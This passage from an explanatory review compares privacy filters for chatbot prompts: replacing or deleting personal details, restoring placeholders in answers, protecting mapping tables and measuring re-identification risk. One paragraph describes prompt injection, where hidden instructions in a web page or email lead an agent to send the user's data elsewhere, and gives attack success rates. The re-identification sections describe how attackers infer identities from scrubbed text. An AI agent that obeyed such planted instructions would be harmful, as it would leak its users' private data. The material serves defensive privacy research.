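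Surrogates had a much smaller advantage over deletion where tone or method mattered more than the facts. In personal conversations, answers to prompts with an invented health problem scored 1.64 points higher than answers to prompts with the problem deleted, because the model could still respond with sympathy, but about four points lower than answers to prompts with the real one. When the user wanted help solving a problem, replacing a sum of money with an invented one scored 1.33 points higher than deleting it, because the model could show how to do the calculation.

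These figures are rough because the prompts contain 1,920 statements across 42 combinations of request and data, or about 46 per combination on average, so a few odd prompts could shift any one figure. Liu and colleagues also describe no step for restoring the real values before scoring, so the scores are probably too low for surrogates that a program could easily have swapped back. Restoring the real values would not undo the effect of a false diagnosis on the model's reasoning.

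Changes to a prompt can also interact. Liu and colleagues deleted statements in pairs and calculated an interaction score, which is the change in quality from deleting both, minus the sum of the changes from deleting each alone:

I = ΔR(A, B) − (ΔR(A) + ΔR(B))

Suppose a user asks for a weekly timetable and mentions being a student and studying every evening. If either statement is enough for a good answer, deleting one doesn't affect the quality, and deleting both lowers it by, say, 4 points. The score is the change from deleting both minus the sum of the changes from deleting each alone, so here it is −4 − (0 + 0) = −4. If a good answer needs both statements, deleting either one lowers the quality by 4 points and deleting the other as well lowers it no further, so the score is −4 − (−4 − 4) = +4.

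Liu and colleagues interpret it the opposite way. They found a score of +4.14 for pairs of social and behavioural facts and attributed it to redundancy, with "student" and "studying" as their example. Their formula gives a redundant pair a negative score, so their explanation is wrong, though the measurement may be right. The formula is still useful for designing filters. A filter that tests deletions one at a time would find that the timetable still works when either statement is removed, so it would delete both and spoil the answer.

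Evidence from longer documents is mixed. *CIPHER* (Roy Chowdhury, Roy Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B on questions that required it to search about 40 records at a time, comparing redacted records with the same records after the gaps were filled with plausible values. Averaged over seven ways of asking the questions, filling the gaps raised scores by 7.6 points for Indian police reports and 3.7 for hospital discharge notes, but lowered them by 5.5 for complaints to a US consumer agency. For the complaints, the answers shared more words with the correct ones, but fewer answers were right, perhaps because the invented names distracted the model.

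The police result is weak evidence for surrogates because the original reports were available, so the filled-in version could keep their real wording. Much of the gain also came from a single method, asking plain questions without examples, whose score rose from 9.8 to 33.0. Even the best scores in the main experiments stayed below 50.

### How much a task can spare

Experiments that change every sensitive value in a prompt don't distinguish details the model needed from details it could ignore. *PromptPET* (Yang, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) separated the two. In 2,182 real chatbot prompts, the researchers marked 7,911 phrases that an advertiser could use to profile the user, including hobbies and topics of interest as well as personal facts. A small model on the user's side rated how much each phrase mattered to the request. GPT-4.1 then answered the altered prompts, and the researchers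 scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how closely it matched the answer to the original prompt.

An unaltered prompt scored only 0.90 for similarity between answers, because the model doesn't give the same answer twice. With every marked phrase changed, the average was 0.63 for redaction, 0.65 for generalization to a label such as [Health], and 0.67 for surrogates. With each method, 28% to 30% of prompts scored below 0.5, while the rest scored much higher. The importance ratings predicted which prompts would be most affected. Deleting the third of the phrases rated least important lowered similarity by 0.04, compared with 0.20 for the third rated most important.

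The three techniques did about equally badly because many of the phrases were the subject of the question. A request for a therapist loses its meaning if the word "therapist" is deleted or changed. Yang and colleagues propose leaving such a phrase in place and adding a decoy question, about a dentist for example, whose answer a program then removes. This method scored 0.76. It may make a profile of the user's interests less accurate, but it can't hide a patient's name because it sends the true value to the provider.

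*Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* measured how much personal detail a prompt can lose before the answer gets worse. The method first tries hiding and generalizing each detail by itself, and leaves the detail unchanged if both make the answer worse. It then starts from the most heavily masked version of the prompt and makes one detail at a time more specific, working roughly from the most private version to the least, until the answer is acceptable. For open-ended prompts, GPT-4o judged whether an answer was acceptable. For exam questions, the model had to be right five times out of five.

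The study calls its strongest treatment redaction, but it replaced personal details with labels such as [NAME1] and put the real values back before judging the answer. On open-ended prompts, 85.7% of the details could be replaced this way for GPT-5, another 8.6% could be made more general, and 5.7% had to be sent as written. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest model and small enough to run on a phone, only 19.3% could be replaced. The other seven models fell between 60% and 83%. These results are evidence for placeholders, but they don't show that GPT-5 would do as well if every detail were replaced with the same [REDACTED] mark.

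On multiple-choice questions from medicine and law, GPT-4.1 could do without 98% of the details. That figure is inflated because the team kept only questions that all nine models, including the smallest, had answered correctly five times in a row, and questions that easy may have few details that matter.

This seems to contradict the finding of Deußer and colleagues that stronger models lose more from masking. One difference is that Deußer and colleagues masked everything their tool found and recorded how far the score fell, while the data minimization search changed only details the task could do without. GPT-5 might manage without 94 details in 100 and still fail if it lost the other six, so a strong model can tolerate a lot of masking and still do much worse when a filter masks everything.

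Both studies used MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. When placeholders replaced everything, including some of the answer options, models lost between three and seven points on it. With the search, and with only the easy questions kept, most models could do without more than 90% of the details in the medical and legal questions. No experiment in this section used a model newer than GPT-5, from 2025, to write the answers, and the models that Deußer and colleagues tested are from 2024, so the exact percentages will have changed since.

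The search can't run in a live filter because it needs the answer to the full prompt for comparison, and by then the provider has the data. A model could instead be asked which details it needs, but all nine models in the same study tended to reveal more than the search had shown to be necessary. Most preferred to generalize a detail rather than hide it, even when they were told that hiding protected more. Liu and colleagues trained a small local model to make the choice, and in its most private setting it still left 40.5% of the sensitive statements in the prompt.

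For some tasks, it hardly matters whether private details are deleted or replaced. In *Redakto*, Saha, Röhr and Bießmann (2026) trained small models to predict from case documents whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation, which rarely depends on details such as the applicant's name. The documents contained 86 private details on average. The models scored between 0.84 and 0.86 on the original text and between 0.82 and 0.86 after masking, whether the masks were type labels, random strings or rows of X's. But these models only sorted documents into two classes, so the results are weak evidence about written answers.

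*Tau-Eval* (2025) also found that the effect depends on the task. After anonymization, models could still judge whether a review was positive, but they got noticeably worse at detecting fake news and at deciding whether one statement follows from another. No single measure of text quality reliably predicted these losses, which is another reason to be careful with similarity scores like Jathanna's.

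Placeholders usually work well in letters and emails, because the model mostly copies them into the draft and the program then replaces them with the real names. Cover letters are harder, because a good one is tailored to the employer, and [COMPANY_1] could be a software firm or a university. The filter can add a short description, such as "a large software company". This helps the model tailor the letter, but it also makes the company easier to guess, and the model may copy the description into the draft.

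### A treatment for each kind of value

Models are poor at identifying which values they need to answer a request, so a default for each kind of value is a sensible starting point. The defaults below assume that someone can override them when the request is about the value itself.

**Names** should become numbered placeholders. The MuSR scores show why the numbers matter, and the data minimization results show that good models rarely need the name itself. A surrogate of the same gender is better when the wording depends on gender, as in a French letter, and surrogates seldom lead the model to a wrong conclusion. They also help if a model tends to drop or alter placeholders, because the original names are then harder to restore. Public names are an exception. Yang and colleagues give the example of someone asking where to obtain a particular title, a request that makes no sense once a filter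 has deleted the title.

**Dates** are often unnecessary, so the filter can delete them. If a person's age matters, "aged 55" is as useful to the model as a date of birth and identifies the person less. In a medical history or a legal dispute, the model needs the order of events and the time between them. Moving every date by the same number of days preserves both, but the answer may be wrong if it depends on a weekday, a season or a change in the law. None of these experiments tested shifted dates. The nearest evidence is the euro question, where placeholders hid which of two values was larger. Placeholders for dates would similarly hide which event came first.

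**Amounts** should usually stay, because they seldom identify anyone once the names are gone, and the model can't calculate without them. If the amount is confidential, the safest method is to use placeholders, ask the model for a formula, and do the arithmetic locally. Surrogates are a poor choice whenever the user wants the result of a calculation, as the £370 debt shows. Liu and colleagues found a small advantage for invented sums, but it came from showing the right method, which is enough only for a user who doesn't need the right figure. When the amount is both the secret and the point of the question, like the lawyer's £41 million, no treatment can hide it and still get a useful answer.

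How to handle a **place** depends on its role in the prompt. Jathanna's program keeps "Wyoming" when someone asks about the state's tax benefits and replaces it when someone lives there. This is a good rule, and the eclipse question is an example of what happens without it. A place that is only background can be replaced with a placeholder, or with a region if the model needs to know the climate or the legal system. For local searches, the program moves the street address slightly, but if the prompt mentions a subject such as abortion, HIV or domestic violence, it replaces the address completely, on the view that even the city can be too revealing.

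**Diagnoses** should stay if the request depends on them and be removed if it doesn't. A filter should not replace them with invented ones when the model has to act on the facts, the situation in which Liu and colleagues found the 14-point gap. If an illness is rare enough to identify the patient, a broader term such as "a chronic neurological condition" is a compromise, but it will also make the advice vaguer. The nurse's request depends on the diagnosis but not on the date of birth or the town. The filter could send "Draft a letter asking [COMPANY_1] to shorten the shifts of [PERSON_1], who has multiple sclerosis", which includes everything the model needs to make the case.

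## Restoring the real values in the answer

If the filter sends the nurse's request with placeholders, the draft comes back addressed to [COMPANY_1] on behalf of [PERSON_1], and a program has to put the real names back. Many restoration errors start before the prompt is sent, when the program decides, for example, whether two mentions of a surname refer to the same person.

### The round trip, step by step

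Suppose a housing adviser types: "Daniel Price rents 8 Tanner Street from Ruth Okafor. Price reported a broken boiler on 3 May, and Okafor has not replied. Write to her asking for a repair within 14 days." A filter that uses placeholders would handle this as follows.

1. The detector marks "Daniel Price", "8 Tanner Street", "Ruth Okafor", and the later "Price" and "Okafor". It leaves the date, which the letter needs.
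2. The program groups mentions of the same person. "Price" matches Daniel Price's surname and nobody else's, so it joins that group, and "Okafor" joins Ruth Okafor's.
3. Each group gets one placeholder. Daniel Price becomes [PERSON_1], Ruth Okafor [PERSON_2] and the address [ADDRESS_1].
4. The program saves these pairs in the mapping table on the adviser's computer.
5. It sends the model "[PERSON_1] rents [ADDRESS_1] from [PERSON_2]. [PERSON_1] reported a broken boiler on 3 May", and so on.
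6. The model writes "Dear [PERSON_2], I am writing on behalf of [PERSON_1], your tenant at [ADDRESS_1]. [PERSON_1] reported a broken boiler on 3 May." The program searches this text for anything that looks like a placeholder.
7. It looks up each placeholder in the table and inserts the real value.
8. It checks that no placeholders are left and shows the adviser the letter.

The finished letter uses Daniel Price's full name twice because the table holds only one form of each name. A human writer would have put "Mr Price" the second time. The adviser can fix that in seconds, but other failures are harder to spot.

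### Two people merged, or one person split

Suppose the landlord, Ruth Price, has the same surname as the tenant. A program that groups people by surname alone would send "[PERSON_1] rents [ADDRESS_1] from [PERSON_1]", and the letter might come back addressed to the tenant. An early version of Beskorovainyi's engine, pii-roundtrip, merged a landlord and a tenant in this way. Beskorovainyi considers this error worse than a leak because the user is unlikely to notice it. The adviser would probably catch it in a three-sentence note but miss it on page twelve of a lease.

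The engine now compares first names, initials and gender as well as surnames, and gives any ambiguous mention its own placeholder. With two people called Price, "Price reported a broken boiler" becomes "[PERSON_3] reported a broken boiler". Daniel Price then has two placeholders, so the model may write about a third person who doesn't exist. The table still turns [PERSON_3] back into "Price", which is what the adviser typed. The program should give ambiguous mentions separate placeholders even though this loses information, because merging two people can put the wrong name in the letter.

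Values other than names can also merge into one placeholder. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) note in *PAAC* that their program may give the same placeholder to a number that is a year in one sentence and a sum of money in another. The right number is restored in both places, but the model may have treated the year as a sum of money.

### Placeholders that the model alters, drops or invents

To test restoration, Beskorovainyi had two small models, Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 4 12B, each write a summary and a reply letter for 190 synthetic documents in UK English and 190 in Russian. That made 760 answers per language. In English, the scoring program recorded one failed placeholder, but a manual check showed that it had been restored correctly.

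This result depends on a search that tolerates small changes to the placeholders. Models sometimes leave out a bracket or add a word, as in [RECIPIENT_ADDRESS_1]. Gemma altered 63 of the English placeholders and Qwen altered two, and the engine restored them all. Pii-guard, the Russian tool, uses longer tags that resemble web page code, and its own restorer accepts only exact copies. In one answer Gemma left the closing slash out of 29 tags, and pii-guard could not restore any of those values. A more tolerant restorer recovered all 29.

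The program in *PromptGraph* (Gu, Wan and colleagues, 2026) instead restores a placeholder only if its identifier is in the table and the placeholder passes a consistency check. It leaves anything else unresolved, which prevents a malformed or fabricated placeholder from pulling a sensitive value out of the table. A tolerant search is fine when the answer goes only to the person who typed the names, but the strict rule is safer when the text goes straight to someone else.

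PromptGraph also decides which phrases to replace. It scores how much each phrase reveals, either directly or as a clue to something sensitive, and links phrases that help a local model predict each other. Each link has a weight of up to 1. Hiding a phrase is worthwhile if the gain, which is its privacy score minus 0.2 times the total weight of the links that hiding it would break, is positive. If "Daniel Price" scores 0.9 and has one link of weight 0.5, the gain is 0.9 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.8, so the program hides the name. If "broken boiler" scores 0.1 and has links totalling 1.5, the gain is 0.1 − 0.2 × 1.5 = −0.2, so the phrase stays.

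The program's placeholders, such as [P1], don't show a type, which keeps the provider from telling a name from a diagnosis but also keeps the model from doing so. In tests with three small models, PromptGraph gave the best answers in six of nine comparisons with other methods. On medical exam questions, however, the models were right only 25% to 34% of the time, and guessing would score 25% if the questions had four options. The tests didn't measure how often the strict rule left a placeholder unrestored.

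A model can also drop a placeholder. When Beskorovainyi ran pii-guard with its own instructions to the model, Qwen used no tags in 25 of 40 answers, and instead described the people in words or left them out. The adviser's letter would then begin "Dear landlord", and searching for the placeholder could not restore the name. Hu, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Reversibility-Verified De-identification for Cloud-Local LLM Inference*, point out more generally that a mapping table fails when the answer expresses the same thing in different words.

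Their system therefore tests the altered text before sending it. A local model tries to answer questions about the task from that text, to check whether the filter has removed too much. It also tries to guess the hidden details. If the text fails, the system revises it, and if revision doesn't help, a person reviews it. On a benchmark where only some of the sensitive details mattered to the task, the system released 67.5% of texts automatically. The rest went to a reviewer, which would be a lot of work for an office that sends hundreds of prompts a day.

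Finally, models invent placeholders. In Beskorovainyi's main test, Qwen did this 21 times in English and 85 times in Russian, and Gemma never did. Most of the saved examples were an [ORG_2] in a reply to a certificate that named only one organisation. The table has no entry for [ORG_2], so no tool can restore it, and the user has to fix it in the letter. This is likely to happen more often when the model has to continue a story or a report. *A General Pseudonymization Framework for Cloud-Based LLMs* (2025) doesn't test that task because the new text may contain people and places that weren't in the prompt.

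### Surrogates that collide with real names

A failed restoration is harder to see with surrogates, because the name left in the letter looks real. Jathanna's program searches the answer in three passes. It first looks for each complete surrogate, starting with the longest. If it doesn't find one, it looks for the separate words of the name, in case the model used only part of it. Last, it looks for near matches.

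The second pass can corrupt unrelated text. If the surrogate is "Ashley Wise" and the answer also mentions Ashley County, replacing every "Ashley" would change the county's name. The program therefore skips this pass for any surrogate that it has already found in full. As a result, if Daniel Price's surrogate is "Martin Cole" and the model writes "Martin Cole" once and "Mr Cole" after that, the program restores only the first mention, and the landlord receives a letter that still calls him "Mr Cole". Jathanna found no unrestored surrogates in a test of 1,124 short prompts, but recommends monitoring for them in real use.

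A surrogate may also match the name of a real person in the text. If Martin Cole is the surrogate for Daniel Price, and the heating engineer is really called Martin Cole, restoration will change the engineer's name to Daniel Price. Jathanna's program gives each value a different surrogate. A filter should also reject any surrogate that shares a word with the document.

### Names that change their endings

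English names hardly change, apart from the "'s" in "Price's boiler". Russian names take different endings depending on their role in the sentence, so the program must work out which form to use. Beskorovainyi's engine restored 94.6% of Russian name placeholders in Qwen's answers and 94.7% in Gemma's, against a target of 99%. About a quarter of the Russian answers contained at least one wrong name.

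Beskorovainyi checked all 288 Russian failures by hand. In 199, the table had the right name but the engine inserted the wrong form. Nearly all of these errors came from a component borrowed from pii-guard, which often produced a plural, such as "Kharitony" for "Kharitonov". In 82 cases the engine had already stored the name incorrectly, and in the other seven the scoring was wrong. An engine that returned names only in their basic form would avoid the false plurals but would produce many ungrammatical sentences.

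The score depends heavily on how strict the scoring is. Earlier versions of the scoring program accepted the plurals and would have put Russian restoration at 99.8% or better. They also compared names only with what the engine had stored, so they gave a perfect score to an earlier engine that had stored 151 of 1,097 Russian names incorrectly.

Even the latest version doesn't check whether a value has returned to the right place. It counts a value as restored if it appears anywhere in the text, so a letter to Daniel Price about a tenant called Ruth Okafor would score 100% even if the names were swapped. The score also leaves out dropped and invented placeholders. The near-perfect English result therefore shows that the engine can reverse its own substitutions, at least with two small models and synthetic documents, but not that the letters were correct.

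### Several messages and retrieved documents

In a longer conversation, the same person needs the same stand-in in every message. Yuan and colleagues use a program that can add entries to its table but never removes any. It applies the whole table to each new message, so a name found in the first message stays hidden even if the detector misses it in the tenth.

Some filters replace personal data only once a conversation has revealed enough to identify someone. The filter in *CAMP* (Panjwani, 2026) gives each type of data a weight and adds 30% of that weight for every other type seen so far. A name has a weight of 0.6 and a city 0.5, so together they score 1.1 × 1.3 = 1.43. If the user later mentions an employer, with a weight of 0.3, the score rises to 1.4 × 1.6 = 2.24. This exceeds the threshold of 2.0, so the filter replaces the real values throughout the conversation history before sending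 it again.

Panjwani reports that this reduced the exposure of personal data to zero in four invented conversations. That can't be right for the early messages, because the program doesn't replace names until the score reaches the threshold. Before then, it removes only a few types of data, such as bank card numbers, and sends the rest unchanged. The provider may still have those messages in its logs. Someone who compared the old history with the rewritten one could also match each surrogate to the real name. Replacing names from the first message is safer.

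Many systems also search a collection of documents and add the relevant passages to the prompt. Jathanna's program replaces personal data in the documents with surrogates before indexing them, and keeps each real value and its surrogate in one table that all conversations share. The question and the index must use the same surrogate for each person. If the question gives Daniel Price a new one, the search won't find his tenancy file. The program also can't delete the table when a conversation ends, because the table has to last as long as the documents.

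### When an agent needs the real value

An agent is a model that works through a task by calling tools, such as an email program or a booking system. An email tool can't send anything to [EMAIL_1], so a program has to supply the real address. According to *ToolMinimize* (2026), one request may trigger 5 to 20 tool calls, each of which may pass personal data to another company.

In the system that Yuan and colleagues built, a cloud model plans the task using placeholders only. To find what is left of someone's bank balance after rent, for example, it outputs subtract(BALANCE, RENT), and a program on the user's device inserts the real figures and runs the calculation. A small local model then summarizes the result, and the program replaces any sensitive values in the summary with placeholders before sending it to the cloud model, which plans the next step. Using surrogates instead would bring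 back the problem of the £370 debt, because the cloud model might do the subtraction itself with the false figures.

This protection makes the agent less successful. On simulated retail service tasks, it completed 89.8% with nothing hidden and 58.5% under the strictest privacy setting, which still let 16.2% of the private values through. A single cloud model behind a conventional filter completed 28.4% of the tasks and leaked 51.5% of the values. The method also needs good tools, such as a map or flight search, because the cloud model can't use what it learned in training about a destination that the filter has hidden.

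The program should restore each value as late as possible, because an agent copies text into its search queries, stored notes and logs. *BodhiPromptShield* (Ma, Wu and Yan, 2026) compared early and late restoration on 200 tasks. When the program restored values while the agent was still planning, 51.0% of the protected values were readable in the text the agent worked from, compared with 1.6% when it waited until the final, authorised action. That gap follows almost directly from the design, so what the agent itself wrote before the final step is a better test. Its draft actions contained 4.8% of the identifiers with early restoration, 2.7% with late restoration and 13.7% with no protection.

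In Ma and colleagues' table, late restoration scored 2.26 for helpfulness on a three-point scale and early restoration scored 2.15, although they describe late restoration as 0.11 points worse. The difference is within the margin of error, so restoring the values late doesn't seem to reduce helpfulness.

Each tool should also get only the values it needs. A repair service needs Daniel Price's address but not his landlord's name. ToolMinimize checks every call just before it runs, using a list of the data each tool requires.

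Restoration can also help an attacker. If a web page or email contains hidden instructions to send the user's data elsewhere, the agent may follow them and the program may fill in the real values. Ma and colleagues tried 74 such attacks, which succeeded 74.3% of the time with no protection and 63.5% when the program restored values only for recipients named in the user's own request. That difference could be due to chance, but the restriction is still worth having because an attacker who succeeds will usually get a placeholder instead of a bank account number.

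### Protecting the mapping table

The provider's logs contain only stand-ins, so anyone who wants to recover the real values needs the mapping table. The table also collects the most sensitive values from every document it covers, which makes it a better target than any one of those documents.

Both Jathanna and Beskorovainyi encrypt the table of real values with AES-256-GCM, a standard method that hides the contents and reveals tampering. Jathanna's program creates one random secret for the device and derives a separate key from it for each conversation, so a thief who gets one key can open only one table. The secret is stored in a file on the same computer. File permissions keep other users out, but they won't stop someone who steals the machine and reads the disk directly, unless the whole disk is encrypted. Beskorovainyi's engine derives the key from a password using scrypt, a function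 that is deliberately slow in order to slow down guessing. The key doesn't have to be on the disk, but a user who forgets the password loses the table.

The history that Jathanna's program keeps for display on screen also contains the real names, so it needs the same protection as the table. The paper describes encryption only for the table.

For a company server, Ma and colleagues recommend keeping the table out of prompts, search indexes and ordinary logs. Each credential for restoring values should work for one session and expire quickly, and a log that nobody can edit should record every restoration. When they simulated several thefts against this design, a stolen session credential exposed all of that session's values but none from other sessions, while a stolen master secret exposed everything. The master secret is therefore safer in a specialised hardware device than on the server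 that handles the prompts.

The program should delete the table as soon as it has restored the last answer that needs it. Panjwani's program keeps the table only in memory and discards it when the session ends, which is the simplest safe choice for a single letter. If the adviser expects to continue the conversation next week, the program has to keep the table until the case closes. It must then delete any backups too, because an old copy can still reverse every stand-in in the provider's logs.

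## Testing whether a person can still be identified

After the program deletes the mapping table, nobody can look up who [PERSON_1] was, but a reader can still try to work it out from the details the filter left in the text.

### Counting who is left

Suppose the filter removes Helen Marsh's name, but the prompt still describes a woman, born in 1971, who lives in Whitby and works for a ferry company. Assume that the town has 12,000 residents and about 6,000 of them are women. If their ages are spread evenly over 80 years, about 75 were born in 1971. If one in 25 of those works for the ferry company, only three women fit the description, even though the prompt no longer includes a name.

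A stranger who had narrowed the search to three women would have a one in three chance of picking Helen Marsh. A colleague who knows that she has multiple sclerosis, which the prompt also mentions, would do much better, because if one woman in 400 has the illness, there is only about a 0.5% chance that either of the other two has it.

A full date of birth narrows the search even faster. Eighty years contain about 29,000 dates, so the town has on average only 0.2 other women born on the same day as Helen Marsh, and about four times in five it has none. *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) cites Latanya Sweeney's estimate from 2000 that postcode, date of birth and gender together single out 87% of Americans.

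The standard measure of this risk is k-anonymity, which Sweeney set out in 2002. A table of records is k-anonymous if every person in it shares their quasi-identifiers with at least k − 1 others. In the example, k is 3. When k is 5, a reader who knows all the quasi-identifiers has at most a one in five chance of picking the right person.

Five is the most common threshold, and the UK's standard for health data uses it. *Operationalizing the Motivated Intruder* (Grötzner and Tippe, 2026) lists others. Hungary's statistics office accepts three, while France's requires five for social and employment data and 11 for tax data. The UN's humanitarian office wants a risk of 5% or lower, which means groups of at least 20 people. Choosing a threshold requires judging how much harm identification would do, which can't be calculated.

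A large k doesn't always keep sensitive information private. If all five people who fit a description have the same illness, a reader who knows that Helen Marsh is one of them learns her diagnosis without knowing which one she is. Calculating k exactly also requires a table of everyone a prompt might describe, which nobody has, so k is always an estimate for prompts.

### RAT-Bench: measuring what an attacker can infer

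Krčo and colleagues used US census data to test whether a person can still be identified. The records give nine facts about each person: state, gender, date of birth, race, marital status, education, employment status, occupation and citizenship. For each of 100 people, they chose five facts that together almost single the person out and added one invented direct identifier, such as a name, phone number or address. GPT-4.1 then wrote a conversation that mentioned all six details, set in a doctor's appointment, a chatbot session or a meeting.

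Each conversation has three versions. The plain version gives the details in their usual form, such as "I live in the state of California". The unusual version uses slang, odd formats and interruptions, such as "305 euhm 555 0198" for a phone number. The third version only implies the facts (but not the direct identifiers), for instance through a remark about catching the BART, San Francisco's train system, to work.

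Twelve anonymization tools processed the texts. Some were recognisers of the kind that Presidio uses, and others were language models instructed to remove personal details. GPT-4.1 then acted as the attacker and guessed the personal details from each altered text, and a program checked its guesses. If it got a direct identifier right, the risk was 1. Otherwise, the program estimated the chance that someone in the US population who matches all the correctly guessed facts is the right person. If the attacker recovers only the gender and the state, the risk is close to zero because millions of people match, but if it also recovers the date of birth and the occupation, the risk may be close to 1. Krčo and colleagues counted a person as re-identified when the risk was above 0.2, the equivalent of fewer than five matching people.

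The table shows the share of people re-identified with some of the tools.

| Tool | Plain | Unusual | Implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| No anonymization | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Azure (Microsoft's cloud service) | 22% | 33% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1 with Anthropic's published prompt | 26% | 58% | 19% |
| Presidio | 41% | 77% | 30% |
| Scrubadub | 37% | 89% | 29% |
| Average of all 12 | 44% | 69% | 28% |

On average, unusual wording raised the rate from 44% to 69%. With plain wording, the tools caught most direct identifiers, and the remaining risk came mainly from the other facts. With unusual wording, the recognisers also missed many names and numbers. The language models still found most direct identifiers, but the rate for GPT-4.1 more than doubled. In a smaller test with plain wording, the rate for Presidio rose from 48% in English to 88% in Spanish, while Azure and GPT-4.1 did about as well in Spanish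 as in English.

Azure had the lowest rates for explicit details partly because it removed so much. It often deleted harmless words such as "patient". In one text, where a speaker called Stella Gemma spells out her name letter by letter, Azure masked "people" and "roll call" but left the spelled-out name in place. GPT-4.1 with Anthropic's prompt kept the text much closer to the original, but the risk was slightly higher and it costs more to run.

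These rates can differ a lot from detector recall, because recall counts every detail equally. Suppose a text describes a married woman in Rhode Island and gives her date of birth. One tool removes "married" and "woman", and another removes the state and the date. Both have a recall of 50%. The first tool's output still fits only about 38 people, because the state has about 1.1 million people and there are 29,000 possible dates of birth. The second tool's output fits tens of millions. In RAT-Bench, most tools hid dates of birth reasonably often but rarely removed more than 20% of facts such as occupation or marital status.

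Telling the model what to look for helps. When the researchers listed all 15 types of detail in Anthropic's prompt, the re-identification rate for GPT-4.1 on a sample of 50 people fell from 30% to 14% for plain wording and from 56% to 42% for unusual wording. They also tested a method in which one model attacks the text and another rewrites it, over several rounds. This cut the rates to 2% and 18% with the exact list of details. With Presidio's standard list, the rates were 56% and 84%, worse than after a single pass by GPT-4.1. An organisation therefore has to identify the quasi-identifiers in its own documents before it can expect good results.

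Clio, an Anthropic method that replaces the whole conversation with a one- or two-sentence summary, kept the rate at 4% or less for all three kinds of wording. A summary could suit the clinic's logs, but it leaves too little detail for writing a letter.

The percentages describe a worst case, because the researchers chose people with unusual combinations of facts. The scoring also favours the attacker by ignoring wrong guesses, which a real attacker couldn't tell from right ones. On the other hand, the attacker was GPT-4.1, an old model, and it had no web search. The researchers also tried GPT-5, but it often refused to guess. RAT-Bench is therefore a good way to compare tools, but it can't be used to predict how many people a clinic's prompts would expose.

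### Clinical notes scrubbed to the US rule

In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether real medical notes can still be traced to patients after scrubbing. The US Safe Harbor rule lets hospitals share notes once they have removed 18 types of identifier, including names, phone numbers and full dates. The team, from New York University, collected 222,949 notes on 170,283 patients of NYU Langone, a large New York hospital, and scrubbed them with Philter, a program that works mainly with patterns and word lists.

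They then trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict six facts from the scrubbed notes: the patient's sex, borough and type of insurance, whether the patient's area was richer or poorer than average, and the year and month of the note. The model got the sex right more than 99.7% of the time. For the borough, it scored 82.8 with the original notes, 78.4 with the scrubbed ones and 58.6 with the diagnosis alone, on a scale where 50 means guessing and 100 means perfect ranking.

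Jiang and colleagues conclude that most of the re-identification risk comes from text that Safe Harbor leaves in, but their scores support only the narrower conclusion that scrubbing hides little about which borough a patient lives in. New York's boroughs each have between about half a million and 2.7 million residents, so inferring a patient's borough and sex is far from enough to identify them.

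To test whether the model could also find individuals, the team had a program search a list of patients. The program kept the most likely values for each of the six facts, found every patient who matched, and picked one at random. The chance of success is the chance that the right patient is among the matches, divided by the number of matches. For example, if 150 people match and the right patient is among them half the time, the chance is 0.5 / 150, or about 0.33%. The best combination of settings reached 0.34%, or about one patient in 290. Always guessing the most common value for each fact reached at most 0.0091%, so the model's best result was about 37 times as high.

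The attacker needed scrubbed notes to train on, from patients whose details were known (1,000 notes were enough to beat guessing), and a full list of the hospital's patients with the same six facts about each. The team had both because it had access to the hospital's records. Someone who finds a leaked chatbot log would probably have neither. Jiang and colleagues call their figure conservative because a determined attacker could narrow the matches with social media or a search agent. That is plausible, but they did not test it.

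They also apply the 0.34% to all 278 million Americans who live in cities and arrive at more than 800,000 exposed people. This doesn't follow, because on a list more than a thousand times longer, far more people would match each set of guesses, so the chance of picking the right one would fall. The figure would hold only if an attacker had a separate list for each hospital.

An older experiment shows how much the attacker's list matters. Morris, Campion and colleagues (2024), in *DIRI*, trained a model to match notes on heart failure patients in New York to a table of several thousand people. The table had up to 14 fields for each patient, including date of birth, address and medical record number, and the researchers chose the notes with the most of these details. The model matched about 90% of the notes before masking and 9% after the best of three tools had masked everything it flagged.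 Some of the remaining matches may come from identifiers the tool missed. But 9% is about 26 times the rate in the other study, where the attacker knew only six rough facts about each patient.

### Rewriting the prompt in broader terms

These tools mostly mask words and leave the rest of the text unchanged. Grötzner and Tippe instead had a language model rewrite prompts so that more people would fit the description. They built on the "motivated intruder" test, which the ICO uses. The test is whether a competent person with the internet, public records and AI tools, but without access to private databases such as police files, could identify someone.

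One method instructs a model to estimate how many people or organisations in the world fit a prompt, and to change the prompt until the estimate is at least five. The model first deletes sensitive details that the request doesn't need. It then replaces names with fictional ones and other details with broader terms. It redacts a detail only if nothing else works. In one prompt, a student mentioned a degree from TU Berlin, a final grade of 1.2 and a particular scholarship. The model judged that this combination fit one person, so it changed the university to "a German technical university" and the grade to "a very good final grade".

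Grötzner and Tippe tested this on 127 prompts. Where the context gave away a trade secret, the rewriting neutralized the risk in 89.9% of cases, compared with 3.1% for Presidio. Where the secret was a single item, such as a project code, the figures were 97.6% and 28.8%. The comparison favors the new method because Presidio is designed to find personal data, not trade secrets. A tool that compares prompts with a company's own documents, as part of OneShield does, would have been a stronger baseline.

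In this study, "neutralized" means that the raters no longer found sensitive information in the text. Nobody tested this by trying to identify anyone. The raters were Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had also done the rewriting, and a human expert, with a second expert to settle disagreements. The experts could not always judge how many people a description would fit. For example, one prompt described a doctoral student in Germany who worked on industrial cybersecurity and had a certain publication history, and they could not agree whether that fitted one person or more than five.

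The method is also hard to run locally. Gemini 2.5 Pro runs in Google's cloud, so a filter that used it in practice would send the original prompt to another company. The researchers used it to stand in for a future local model, because the small models they tried on an ordinary graphics card in 2025 could not reliably spot identifying context. Rewriting took 14 seconds on average and 48 at most.

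Rewriting made some prompts useless. One user asked why the program PhotoMaster Pro X would not activate and gave a licence key and an error code. The filter hid the key but also changed the program's name to "ImageEditor Ultimate". The error code meant nothing for that program, so the answer was generic. In the set of 25 prompts that included this one, human raters found that rewriting had badly damaged 28% of the answers, compared with 16% for Presidio. For prompts with long personal stories, rewriting badly damaged 15% of the answers, compared with 41% for Presidio.

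Grötzner and Tippe conclude that technical prompts like this one cannot be both private and useful. Their example does not fully support this, because the secret was the licence key and the filter could have kept the program's name. Privacy and usefulness do conflict when the detail that identifies the company is also the subject of the question, such as an error in software that only one firm uses. The lawyer's £41 million is another such detail. The researchers suggest asking the user before making a change that would spoil the answer.

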